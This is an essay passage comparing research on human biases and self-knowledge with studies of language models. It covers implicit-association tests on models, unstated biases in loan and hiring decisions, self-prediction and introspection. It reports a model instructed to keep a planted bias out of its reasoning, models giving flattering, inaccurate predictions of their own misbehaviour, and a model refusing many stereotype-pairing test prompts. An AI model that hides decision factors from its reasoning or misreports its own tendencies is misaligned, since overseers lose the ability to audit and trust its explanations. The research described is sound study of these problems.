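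Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 switched trials (13%). The figure rises to at most 26% if every later sign of suspicion is counted. Raters found the reasons participants gave for switched choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants named a feature that only the rejected face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were now shown looked solemn.

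Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness, but some participants may have seen the switch and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two computerised versions, with 64 people in total, that measured pupil size because pupils widen with surprise. Participants' pupils widened on switched trials whether or not they reported a switch. This could happen without the person being aware of the switch, but participants' later accounts also indicated that they had often noticed it. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people were more likely to report a switch when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

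Some people may therefore have invented reasons out of politeness. Someone who noticed the switch but didn't want to make a fuss can give the same false reason as someone who didn't notice it.

### Direct and indirect measures of prejudice

Psychologists who study prejudice face a similar difficulty, because people may not know their own attitudes or may not want to admit them. The best-known indirect measure is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT. In the race version, participants use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. At first, one key is for White faces and pleasant words, and the other is for Black faces and unpleasant words. Then the faces swap keys. The score is the difference in response times between the two arrangements. Many people who endorse equality are slower with the second.

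Researchers disagree about what that delay measures. The traditional view is that it reveals an unconscious attitude that people cannot or will not report. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, finds no evidence that the test measures anything that questionnaires don't, or that it adds practically useful predictions. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe a third view, which has gained ground over the past decade. On this view, people learn to associate things that often appear together in their surroundings, regardless of what they believe.

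The test predicts little about individuals. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* gives an average correlation of 0.079 with 250 outcomes, which explains about 0.6% of the variance. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* reports defenders' reply that a small effect can matter a great deal across a whole society, but also warns that a person's score is too unstable to label anyone as implicitly racist or sexist.

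*Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* argues that a difference in response times is not an act of discrimination. A person who gives egalitarian answers on a questionnaire but shows a delay on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) has not necessarily hidden anything, because the two tests may measure different things.

### Models that pass direct tests

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argued that models may have a similar gap between what they state and what they associate. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They first gave GPT-4 standard tests of social bias, which it passed. For example, when a question about two people lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

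Their indirect test gives the model a shuffled list of words and asks it to write one of two labels, such as "boy" or "girl", after each. For school subjects, the score is

bias = share of science subjects labelled "boy" + share of humanities subjects labelled "girl" − 1

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means every word followed the stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 labelled five of seven sciences "boy" and five of seven humanities "girl", which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

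Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found biased associations for 19 of them. The result is less damning than it sounds because the prompt asks the model to label every word, and the usual associations are the only obvious way to do so. A high score shows that the model has learned the stereotype and will use it when the prompt offers no other basis for choosing.

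A second test measured bias in decisions. In one version, the model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Decisions were also biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than in the first test. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop, and it recommended applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs. Its answers were less biased when it had to say yes or no about one person instead of choosing between two.

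Within single prompts, a one-point higher word-association score was associated with 2.68 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same prompt, so its word list was still in the context when it made the decision. Kumaran and colleagues found that models stick to earlier answers that are still in the context, which could explain some of this relationship.

Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with people's IAT results, because the human test measures response speed while theirs records word choice. When they asked GPT-4 to check its own answers, it mostly failed to spot the bias, but *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes a ChatGPT response that pointed it out immediately. Spotting the bias takes no special self-knowledge, since anyone who reads the model's list of word choices can see the pattern.

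### Reasoning lowers some scores

Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on newer models with and without reasoning, using 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias before. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

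The Claude result is the most informative because it compares the same model with reasoning on and off. The first row compares two different OpenAI models. Llama has no reasoning mode, so the researchers told it to think step by step instead.

If reasoning weakened learned associations in general, it should also affect associations that have nothing to do with social groups. Apsel and Jones tested words like "cause", which has a neutral meaning but usually appears next to bad things (damage, illness), and "restore", which tends to appear next to better ones. Reasoning did not significantly change how any model paired such words with pleasant and unpleasant ones. The drop for stereotypes may therefore come from values that developers train into a model and that the model applies when it reasons. But a model that recognises a test of prejudice can easily give answers that score well. The researchers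 did not analyse the reasoning text, and they accept that a model could show less bias on this test and still be biased elsewhere.

### More work for unexpected pairings

A closer analogue of the IAT would measure how a model processes a pairing, whatever answer it gives. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, do this by counting the reasoning tokens a model uses to reach its answer. They told a model to categorise men with career and women with family, or the reverse, and then gave it a name such as "Steve". The instruction determines the correct answer in both conditions.

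Across ten such tests, four of the five models generally used more tokens when the instruction went against the usual association. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more on average, and the difference was significant in nine tests, with Cohen's d between 0.53 and 1.26. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was significant in eight tests and smaller, with d between 0.12 and 0.72. All five models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the measure detects learned associations of any kind, not just prejudice.

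Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed the pattern on every race and gender test, using more tokens when the instruction agreed with the stereotype. It also refused 21% of all requests, mostly ones that asked for stereotypical pairings. Its reasoning often discussed whether the task was about bias, and "IAT" appeared in it 1,672 times. Longer reasoning can therefore reflect either difficulty in going against an association or objections to the instruction. Lee and Lai analysed the topics of the reasoning, but these did not readily explain the differences in length. People taking the IAT also have to answer quickly, whereas the models were under no time pressure. The human and model results are similar in direction, but this doesn't establish that the delay has the same cause.

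### One sentence about religion

None of these tests compares a decision with the reasons given for it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, do this for seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model decided whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student, and wrote out its reasoning. A factor counts as an unstated bias (they say "unverbalized") if it meets two conditions:

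- Influence: changing the factor shifts the decisions in one direction more than chance would.
- Omission: the model cites the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

"Bias" here has no moral meaning. A lender might have good grounds for using a factor that it never mentions.

To find candidates, a language model read 30 applications from each set and suggested what might influence a decision. It then produced two versions of each application, one with the factor strengthened and one with it removed or reversed. The researchers compared the decisions with McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where both versions got the same decision and looks only at the rest:

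χ² = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of pairs in which only the first version succeeded, and n₂ is the number in which only the second did. If the factor has no effect, n₁ and n₂ should be roughly equal, and χ² should be small. Because the researchers tested many factors, they also required stronger evidence for each one.

In the loan task, the two versions of an application could differ in a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

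A difference of 3.7 points in 2,500 pairs is about 93 decisions. Combined with the published significance level, this implies that about 350 decisions changed in all, some 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Many of the changes were therefore probably random, and an explanation is not incomplete for omitting religion where religion made no difference. But only 12.4% of the 350, or about 43, had an explanation that mentioned religion. Even if all 43 were among the 93 extra decisions in favour of the minority religion, about half of those 93 would still have an explanation that omits religion.

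### Factors the models did cite

The models mentioned many of the other factors. Religion counted as an unstated bias only for Claude, because the other six models cited it too often for it to count as unstated. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open about applicants' backgrounds. In admissions decisions it might cite a student's ethnicity as adding diversity, while in loan decisions it mentioned such details but called them irrelevant.

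In defining unstated bias, Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as cited even when the model dismisses it. Under this definition, a model that called religion irrelevant and then approved more applicants of one religion would not have an unstated bias, although its explanation would be more misleading than not mentioning religion at all. Citing a factor is also no evidence that it is harmless, since a model can openly use an unfair one.

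The unstated effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Every effect of gender favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority applicant, so several of these biases helped groups usually considered disadvantaged. Other effects could hurt such groups. Both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash were up to 4.8 points more likely to lend to applicants whose English seemed proficient.

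This is nearly the opposite of what Bai and colleagues found, where models gave the secretarial jobs to Black applicants. The two studies used models of different ages, but their tasks also differed. Assigning one job each to two people encourages a model to sort them by type, while judging one applicant at a time does not. Post-training against discrimination may also have overcorrected. A model can show a stereotype in its word associations but go against it when making decisions, so neither test can replace the other.

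The method also has weaknesses. Rewriting an application may change more than the intended factor, and the researchers discarded 42% of the candidate factors after checking for this. The model used to classify whether an explanation cited a factor agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. It mostly erred by flagging mentions that the annotators did not find, which would make the method miss unstated biases rather than report false ones.

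### Rerunning a decision

Researchers can rerun a model's decision with one fact changed and no memory of the first attempt. They can't do this with a loan officer or an employer, so the hiring audits described earlier have to compare totals across many firms. The audits can show that employers as a group prefer some names, but they can rarely show that a particular employer rejected a particular person because of a name. The stocking experiment has the same limit, since some of the shoppers who chose the right-hand pair would have chosen it in any position.

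One rerun is not enough for a model either, because its answers vary by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version of an application once, so their evidence also comes from totals over many decisions. They could have run each version of a single application many times, an experiment with no human equivalent. If the model approved the application 80 times out of 100 with one version of the sentence on religion and 55 times out of 100 with the other, we would know that religion affects the decision on that application.

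Choice blindness comes closest, because the card trick exposes a false reason in an individual case. A participant who praises the dark hair of a woman they rejected has given a reason that cannot be right, but the trick doesn't reveal why they preferred the other face.

### Why an omission is not proof of concealment

Developers and auditors want to check how a model reached a decision by reading its chain of thought. This can work on a hard problem, because the model may need the written steps to reach the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this but point out that the text may still omit some of what the model used. In the loan case, a financial reason that fitted both versions equally well could not explain why the decisions differed, much as the weave of the stockings could not explain a choice among identical pairs.

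More training in reasoning does not seem to solve this. On the loan task, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many unstated biases as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a similar model without that training, though not the same ones.

The model may leave religion out of its explanation without hiding the bias. The sentence on religion may slightly change the probabilities of the words that follow, making "high debt" a little more or less likely to lead to "reject". The model would then continue with the kind of justification that loan decisions normally have, which seldom mentions religion. This is a simpler possibility than concealment, which would require the model to represent religion's influence on its decision and leave it out for that reason.

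Most human omissions may be innocent in the same way. Wilson and Dunn's *Self-Knowledge* reviews the ways people fail to know themselves, and concludes that this happens more often because much of the mind is inaccessible than because people suppress unwanted thoughts. But the pupil measurements indicate that people sometimes know what influenced them and don't mention it.

Arcuschin and colleagues also instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and keep this out of its reasoning. Their method detected 85% of these secret biases and classified them in the same way as biases that nobody had planted. It can detect that a bias affected a decision and was left out of the explanation, but it cannot show whether the omission was deliberate.

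Researchers could test for concealment by varying who the model is told will read its reasoning. If a model mentioned religion in its private notes, left it out when told that a compliance officer would check them, and favoured the same applicants both times, concealment would be the natural explanation. If religion was missing from both sets of notes, the model would more likely have omitted it without trying to hide it.

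## Whether people and models can describe their own tendencies

If a user asks a chatbot whether it is biased, it may well reply that it has biases learned from human text. This is almost certainly true, but anyone who has read about language models could say the same without having used this one. People can make equally general admissions about themselves.

A more informative self-report names a bias, its direction and the situations that bring it out. For example, a model might report that it gives in to users more often on questions about law than on arithmetic. To check this, researchers have to measure how often it gives in on each subject. Even a correct report may reflect only general knowledge about models, since most of them might give in more often on law. To show that the report reflects information specific to that model, researchers also have to compare it with a prediction based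 only on how models generally behave.

### Seeing bias in other people

*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) found that people rated themselves less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar and other travellers at an airport. The seminar ratings show the error most clearly, because students might really be less biased than the average American but cannot, on average, be less biased than their own classmates. In another of the paper's studies, participants explained test results in self-serving ways, and saw the bias in a peer's explanation but not in their own.

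*Bias blind spot* describes a questionnaire that measures this tendency with 14 biases. People rate from 1 to 7 how far the average American shows each bias and how far they show it themselves, and the score is the average difference. Someone who gives the average American a 5 and themselves a 4 on every item still has a blind spot, even though they have admitted to all 14 biases. Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, found that the gap was especially large among people who believed strongly that biases exist. It faded when participants predicted their own and other people's behaviour at the same time.

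*Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) attributes the bias blind spot partly to naive realism, the sense that one simply sees things as they are, and partly to people's trust in their own introspection. Someone who searches their thoughts for a bias and finds none will conclude that there is none. *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* (Elashi and Mills, 2015) also found the blind spot in children aged 7 to 10.

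### Predicting one's own behaviour

Predictions of behaviour are easier to check against the facts than ratings of bias. In *The paradox of knowing*, Dunning (2013) describes experiments in which students predicted what they and their peers would do, and the researchers then recorded what students did.

| Behaviour | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for peers | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
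| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

The students had a fairly accurate idea of how people behave but did not apply it to themselves. Even if nearly all of them were too optimistic, their predictions could still have indicated who was more likely to vote. In one voting study, people's predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.51. Peers who had read just five facts about each person did about as well, at 0.48.

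People also underestimate how much a situation affects their own behaviour. Students put their chance of helping someone who had spilled a box of jigsaw pieces at about 90%, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They predicted that 72% of other students would help when alone and 50% in a group. The actual rates were 50% and 23%, so the students overestimated how often others would help but were nearly right about the effect of the group.

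*Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) compared people's ratings of their own everyday behaviour with ratings by close friends and relatives, and checked both against sound recordings from four days of each person's life. The friends and relatives were as accurate as the person. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire argues that people are the best judges of their own inner states, such as anxiety, while those close to them are better judges of their visible behaviour, such as assertiveness. Many of the biases in this comparison are patterns of behaviour, so if Vazire is right, whoever has them should have no special advantage in describing them.

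### Asking a model about itself and about AI in general

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) gave language models a similar prediction test, using nine evaluations of behaviour that included discrimination, sycophancy, cheating on exams and lying under pressure. Each evaluation covers many conditions. For sycophancy, the conditions are exam subjects, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user insists on another. The model predicts its rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores 0.

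The study tested six small or mid-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). It counted the larger models twice, with and without reasoning, which gives twelve entries. The table shows average correlations across models and evaluations.

| What the predictor saw | Model asked about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same model asked about AI agents in general) |
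| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 (another model, given the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (same model asked about AI agents in general) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.35 (average of other models' answers about themselves) |

The figure of 0.24 probably doesn't reflect even modest self-knowledge, because predictions were about as good when the question was about "capable AI agents in general". Both versions of the question use the same test items and differ only in whose behaviour the model has to predict. A model that knows its own peculiarities should predict better when the question is about itself. Predictions for that version were slightly worse, by 0.03, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is an advantage of only 0.03.

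A model that could describe its own behaviour accurately would still do equally well on both versions if it answered the general question by describing itself, much as people assume that others think as they do. To test for this, Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers about itself with the measured behaviour of every model. The answers correlated with the model's own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. If the models had been describing themselves accurately, their answers should have matched their own behaviour much better than that.

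The 0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from an average over several models. Averaging cancels individual errors, so the average might be more accurate than any single model's answer even if each model knew a little about itself.

The result would also mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is with

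model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for instance, the share is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. The actual estimates ran from about 0.04 for exam knowledge, where the same subjects are hard for every model, to about 0.97 for breaking company policy as an airline's customer service agent. So on several evaluations, models differed a lot and still could not say how.

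Two of the nine evaluations, discrimination and sycophancy, measure biases discussed earlier. For discrimination, predictions from the exact questions correlated with behaviour at 0.26 whether the model was asked about itself or about AI in general. For sycophancy, the correlation was 0.37 when the model was asked about itself and 0.43 when asked about AI in general. After statistically removing what other models' behaviour predicts, a model's answers about itself still added a small correlation of 0.12 overall, mostly from these two evaluations. This may reflect self-knowledge or just a careful reading of the questions. None of the evaluations covered anchoring, framing or similar biases.

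The larger models did not describe themselves more accurately than the smaller ones, though the margin of error is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. The correlations for individual models are also imprecise, because each is based on only 7 to 33 conditions.

### The flattering shift

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, was more favourable predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, the predicted rate was 15 percentage points lower when models were given a description and 9 points lower when they were given the exact questions. For exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, predictions were higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs to be replicated.

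The students in Dunning's examples showed the same pattern, with predictions 20 to 27 points more flattering for themselves than for their peers. The jigsaw experiment is a closer parallel because it also compares predictions across situations. The students' predictions for themselves stayed at 90% in both situations, and many models predicted 0% misbehaviour in every condition. Both the students and the models made better predictions when asked about others.

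People and models may well flatter themselves for different reasons. People have a self-image to protect, while a model may have learned that assistants describe themselves as honest and harmless. A flattering answer can also be the more accurate one. Models overestimated how often AI agents in general would cheat on exams by 31 points, but their lower predictions for themselves were almost exactly right on average.

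### Reporting the weights behind a choice

People do much better when they describe how they have just made a deliberate choice. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, such as a home's size and kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes.

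About half of the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these participants, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, and only 35% to 47% identified the right method out of six.

To test whether participants were just inferring their weights from their choices, Morris and colleagues showed all of a person's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. In Nisbett's job application experiment, described in the previous section, observers guessed the influences about as well as participants reported them. The results may differ because the experiments tested different kinds of influence. People choosing a home think about its size, but shoppers do not think about where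 a pair of stockings lies on the table. Morris's participants also knew from the start that they should attend to how they chose. Their success is therefore weak evidence that people can describe their biases, which usually work without anyone attending to them.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, and drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each character. The better option is the one with the higher score:

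score = Σ wᵢ × xᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of an attribute and xᵢ is its value on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose Macbeth is choosing a flat, with a weight of 40 for size and −60 for ceiling height. A large flat with high ceilings (0.9 and 0.8) scores 36 − 48 = −12, and a medium one with low ceilings (0.5 and 0.1) scores 20 − 6 = 14, so he takes the medium one. The researchers trained the models on 50 such choices per character and never showed them the weights.

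The models' reported weights correlated with the weights behind their new choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. After practice in reporting other characters' weights, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. These results are in or near the range for people, but the comparison is loose because people reported their weights just after choosing, while the models reported theirs in a separate conversation.

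This experiment had good controls. The conversations were separate, so the models could not work out the weights from their earlier choices. The weights were random, so common sense was no help, and the same models without the training scored only 0.10 and −0.01. This control serves the same purpose as the question about AI in general, and here the models passed it, though for tastes that the researchers had just trained into them. When the models chose for new characters and reported those weights, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.40 before practice. Common sense could explain these correlations, because it would shape both the choices and the reports. The weights also belonged to Macbeth and other characters, so the models may have learned facts about the characters rather than about themselves. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models looked inward, and the training may only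 have taught them to give matching reports.

### Having a tendency without being able to report it

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open-weight Qwen3 models of several sizes. All learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to regain the moderate accuracy its reports had before training. Early in a separate training run, this model's choices already matched the characters' preferences at 0.82, while its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

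The researchers then looked for the difference inside the network, which processes text in a sequence of layers. In the later version, the learned preferences sat five or six layers earlier. The researchers suggest that the parts of the network that put things into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model gave better reports when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

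They also measured how much each part of the added weights contributed to the models' choices and to their reports. The two patterns had a similarity of 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that did not. This is some of the best evidence that a model's report can depend on the same thing as its behaviour. It counts against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models lack metacognition entirely, although reporting a fictional character's preferences among flats is a modest form of metacognition.

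Models can also describe broader tendencies they learned in training. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained GPT-4.1 models on data known to make them behave badly in general, and then on data that reverses the effect. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first round of training than they did before it or after the second, which shows that the ratings follow the training. But a model that has learned to produce nasty text might describe anyone as harmful. Asking it to rate AI agents in general would test this.

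Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, got models to describe their own trained tendencies using the smallest possible set of added weights. Adding a single fixed list of numbers to the network's internal state reproduced nearly all of the effect. The result held only within each subject area, so a model that can describe one trained tendency may not be able to describe another.

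### Comparing the model with an outsider

Some research on models uses a second model in place of the observers in the study of home and film choices. The second model tries to predict or explain the first model's behaviour, and the first should do this better if it has private information about itself. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found such an advantage. *Masked by Consensus*, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* and *Would this change your answer?*, all from 2026, found little or none.

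| Study | Task | Outsider | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Predict features of its own answer | A model trained on its behaviour | Yes, on simple tasks only |
| *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* | Explain its internal computations | Other models trained to explain them | Yes |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Explain its answers so that others can predict it | Models from other families, some of them stronger | Yes |
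| *Masked by Consensus* | Predict whether its answer is right, from its internal state | The internal states of other models | None against strong models |
| *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* | Predict and explain its own behaviour | Other models trained on the same task | Not consistent |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Predict how a changed prompt affects it | A model trained on the same data | None |

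*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies. But the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements tracked its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

No single difference between the studies explains their disagreement. Even if models were clearly better than outsiders at predicting their own answers, that would not be enough for them to detect their biases. A model can predict its own answer by working out what it would say and then describing it, which no outsider can do as well. But a bias is a difference between two answers, one with the biasing element and one without. A model that works out only its answer to the question about 74% of the testing equipment will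 not discover that the number raised that answer.

### Noticing a change inside the network

Other experiments test whether a model can detect a change to its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a Claude model's activations for a request about one word and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, which introduced the concept without changing the text. The model sometimes reported an injected thought and named the concept.

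*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated this with open-weight models. The models detected injections at moderate rates and never reported one when there was none, so they were not just saying yes. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the injection affected only an earlier part of the conversation. When asked about it, the model still answered "no", but the probability of "yes" rose more than it did for unrelated control questions.

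Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could detect an injected concept by noticing that something is odd, without any awareness of its internal state. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open-weight models often mistook this for an injection, even after the difference was explained. They also re-examined tests in which models learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models, so those tests do not require access to the activations.

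The latest criticism concerns how easy the task is. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, disturbed the activations for one of them and asked the model which one it was. The base model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple formula fitted to the activations found the sentence 99.1% of the time, and 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. The disturbance leaves such an obvious trace that a model can find it without any general ability to inspect its own processing. The model's accuracy also fell to 37.7% when the researchers disturbed the activations six layers later.

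These experiments are even further removed from biases. An injected concept is a disturbance from outside the network, often a large one, whereas anchoring or a preference for one dialect is part of how the network normally works. A model could detect every injection and still detect nothing unusual when an anchor shifts its estimate.

### What an admission of bias is worth

Bayes' rule shows how little a general admission can tell us about a particular model. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that a model favours some loan applicants over others. Say that models with this bias admit that they may be biased 95% of the time, and models without it 90% of the time, because assistants usually talk that way. After the admission, the probability is

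0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90) = 0.57 / 0.93 = 61%

When a model admits to a tendency, it may well be right, but you have learned little. A denial is not much more reassuring, because models tend to predict that they will behave better than they do.

A detailed admission is more useful, mainly as a hint about what to test. If a model reports that it gives in more often on law than on arithmetic, asking it the same question about AI agents in general will show whether the answer is specific to this model. Any difference between the two answers might be self-knowledge, but in Blandfort and Pawar's data it was mostly self-flattery. The measured behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour at 0.53, about twice as well as its own answers did, even when it was shown the exact questions. Someone who cannot test a model directly will therefore usually learn more from tests of similar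 models than from asking the model about its biases.

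## Whether a known bias can be set aside

Knowing about a bias does not remove it. A person or model also has to try to correct it, and do so by the right amount. Suppose a teacher would give an essay 65 marks if it had no name on it, but gives it 70 because a favourite pupil wrote it. She may know that she favours this pupil and want to be fair, but she does not know that the favouritism added five marks. If she takes off ten, the pupil gets 60, which is five marks fewer than a stranger would get for the same essay.

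Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes a survey by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke of attempts to set aside a known bias. In some experiments, awareness of an influence eliminated its effect, and in others people corrected too little. People can also correct too much. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) showed participants words for good or bad traits before they judged someone whose behaviour was ambiguous. Judgements normally moved towards the words, but moved away when the experimenters reminded participants of the earlier task.

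### Warnings and training

Warnings do little against hindsight bias. Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, gave people general-knowledge questions with the right answer circled and asked how probable they would have thought each answer without knowing the right one. One question was whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. People who had not seen the right answer, Chinese, gave it an average probability of 13%, while those who had seen it thought they would have given it 32%.

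In a later experiment, Fischhoff described the bias to one group, showed them an example and advised them to look for reasons why the wrong answer might have seemed right. He also warned them not to overcorrect. The group was just as biased as people who had received no explanation.

The LessWrong post *Hindsight bias* describes a similar failure in a 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski. Participants judged whether a city had been negligent in not guarding against a flood at its drawbridge. Of those who knew the flood had happened, 57% said yes. A warning about hindsight bias lowered this only to 56%.

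In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004), Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39. The effect was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce the bias. But the studies differed in many other ways, and an average over all attempts could hide a method that works.

One promising method is to make people explain how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, physicians who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, though some remained. Fischhoff had only advised people to think of such reasons, which may be why his advice failed. But asking for too many reasons can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker had participants list either two or ten ways an event might have turned out otherwise. Listing ten increased the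 bias, presumably because the difficulty of the task made other outcomes seem unlikely.

Anchoring is also hard to avoid. Wilson and colleagues (1996) reported that anchors still influenced people who had been warned about them. Epley and Gilovich (2005) found that warnings helped when people had thought of the anchor themselves, but not when the experimenter had supplied it.

Training against bias works better on tests given immediately afterwards. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a short course in which people answer three trick questions, learn the right answers and write down what they learned. The course improved their scores on similar questions. It is less clear whether such gains last. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) tested 154 people on ten biases, then again four weeks later.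 Those who had trained by comparing examples improved only on problems about statistical principles. The review *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* looked for studies that measured bias at least two weeks after training and found only twelve suitable ones. It found too little evidence to conclude that training improves everyday decisions.

### Unable or unwilling

People who fail to set information aside may not be trying to. *Intentionally Biased* (Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) describes experiments in which about 70% of participants thought that using the right answer would make their estimates of other people's answers more accurate. In another experiment, participants first said whether they would use the right answer to predict someone else's response. The researchers then gave the right answer to some participants, chosen at random, and only those who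 had said they would use it showed hindsight bias.

Dietvorst and Simonsohn also ran a mock trial in which the main evidence was a confession on a phone call that the police had intercepted without a warrant. When the judge explained the consequences of allowing such searches, more jurors followed the instruction to ignore the call.

These results show that willingness matters, but not that people can reconstruct what they would have thought without the information. A juror can vote "not guilty" while still believing that the defendant confessed. Fischhoff's participants also had no obvious reason to refuse when he directly asked them to avoid the bias.

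### Keeping the information out

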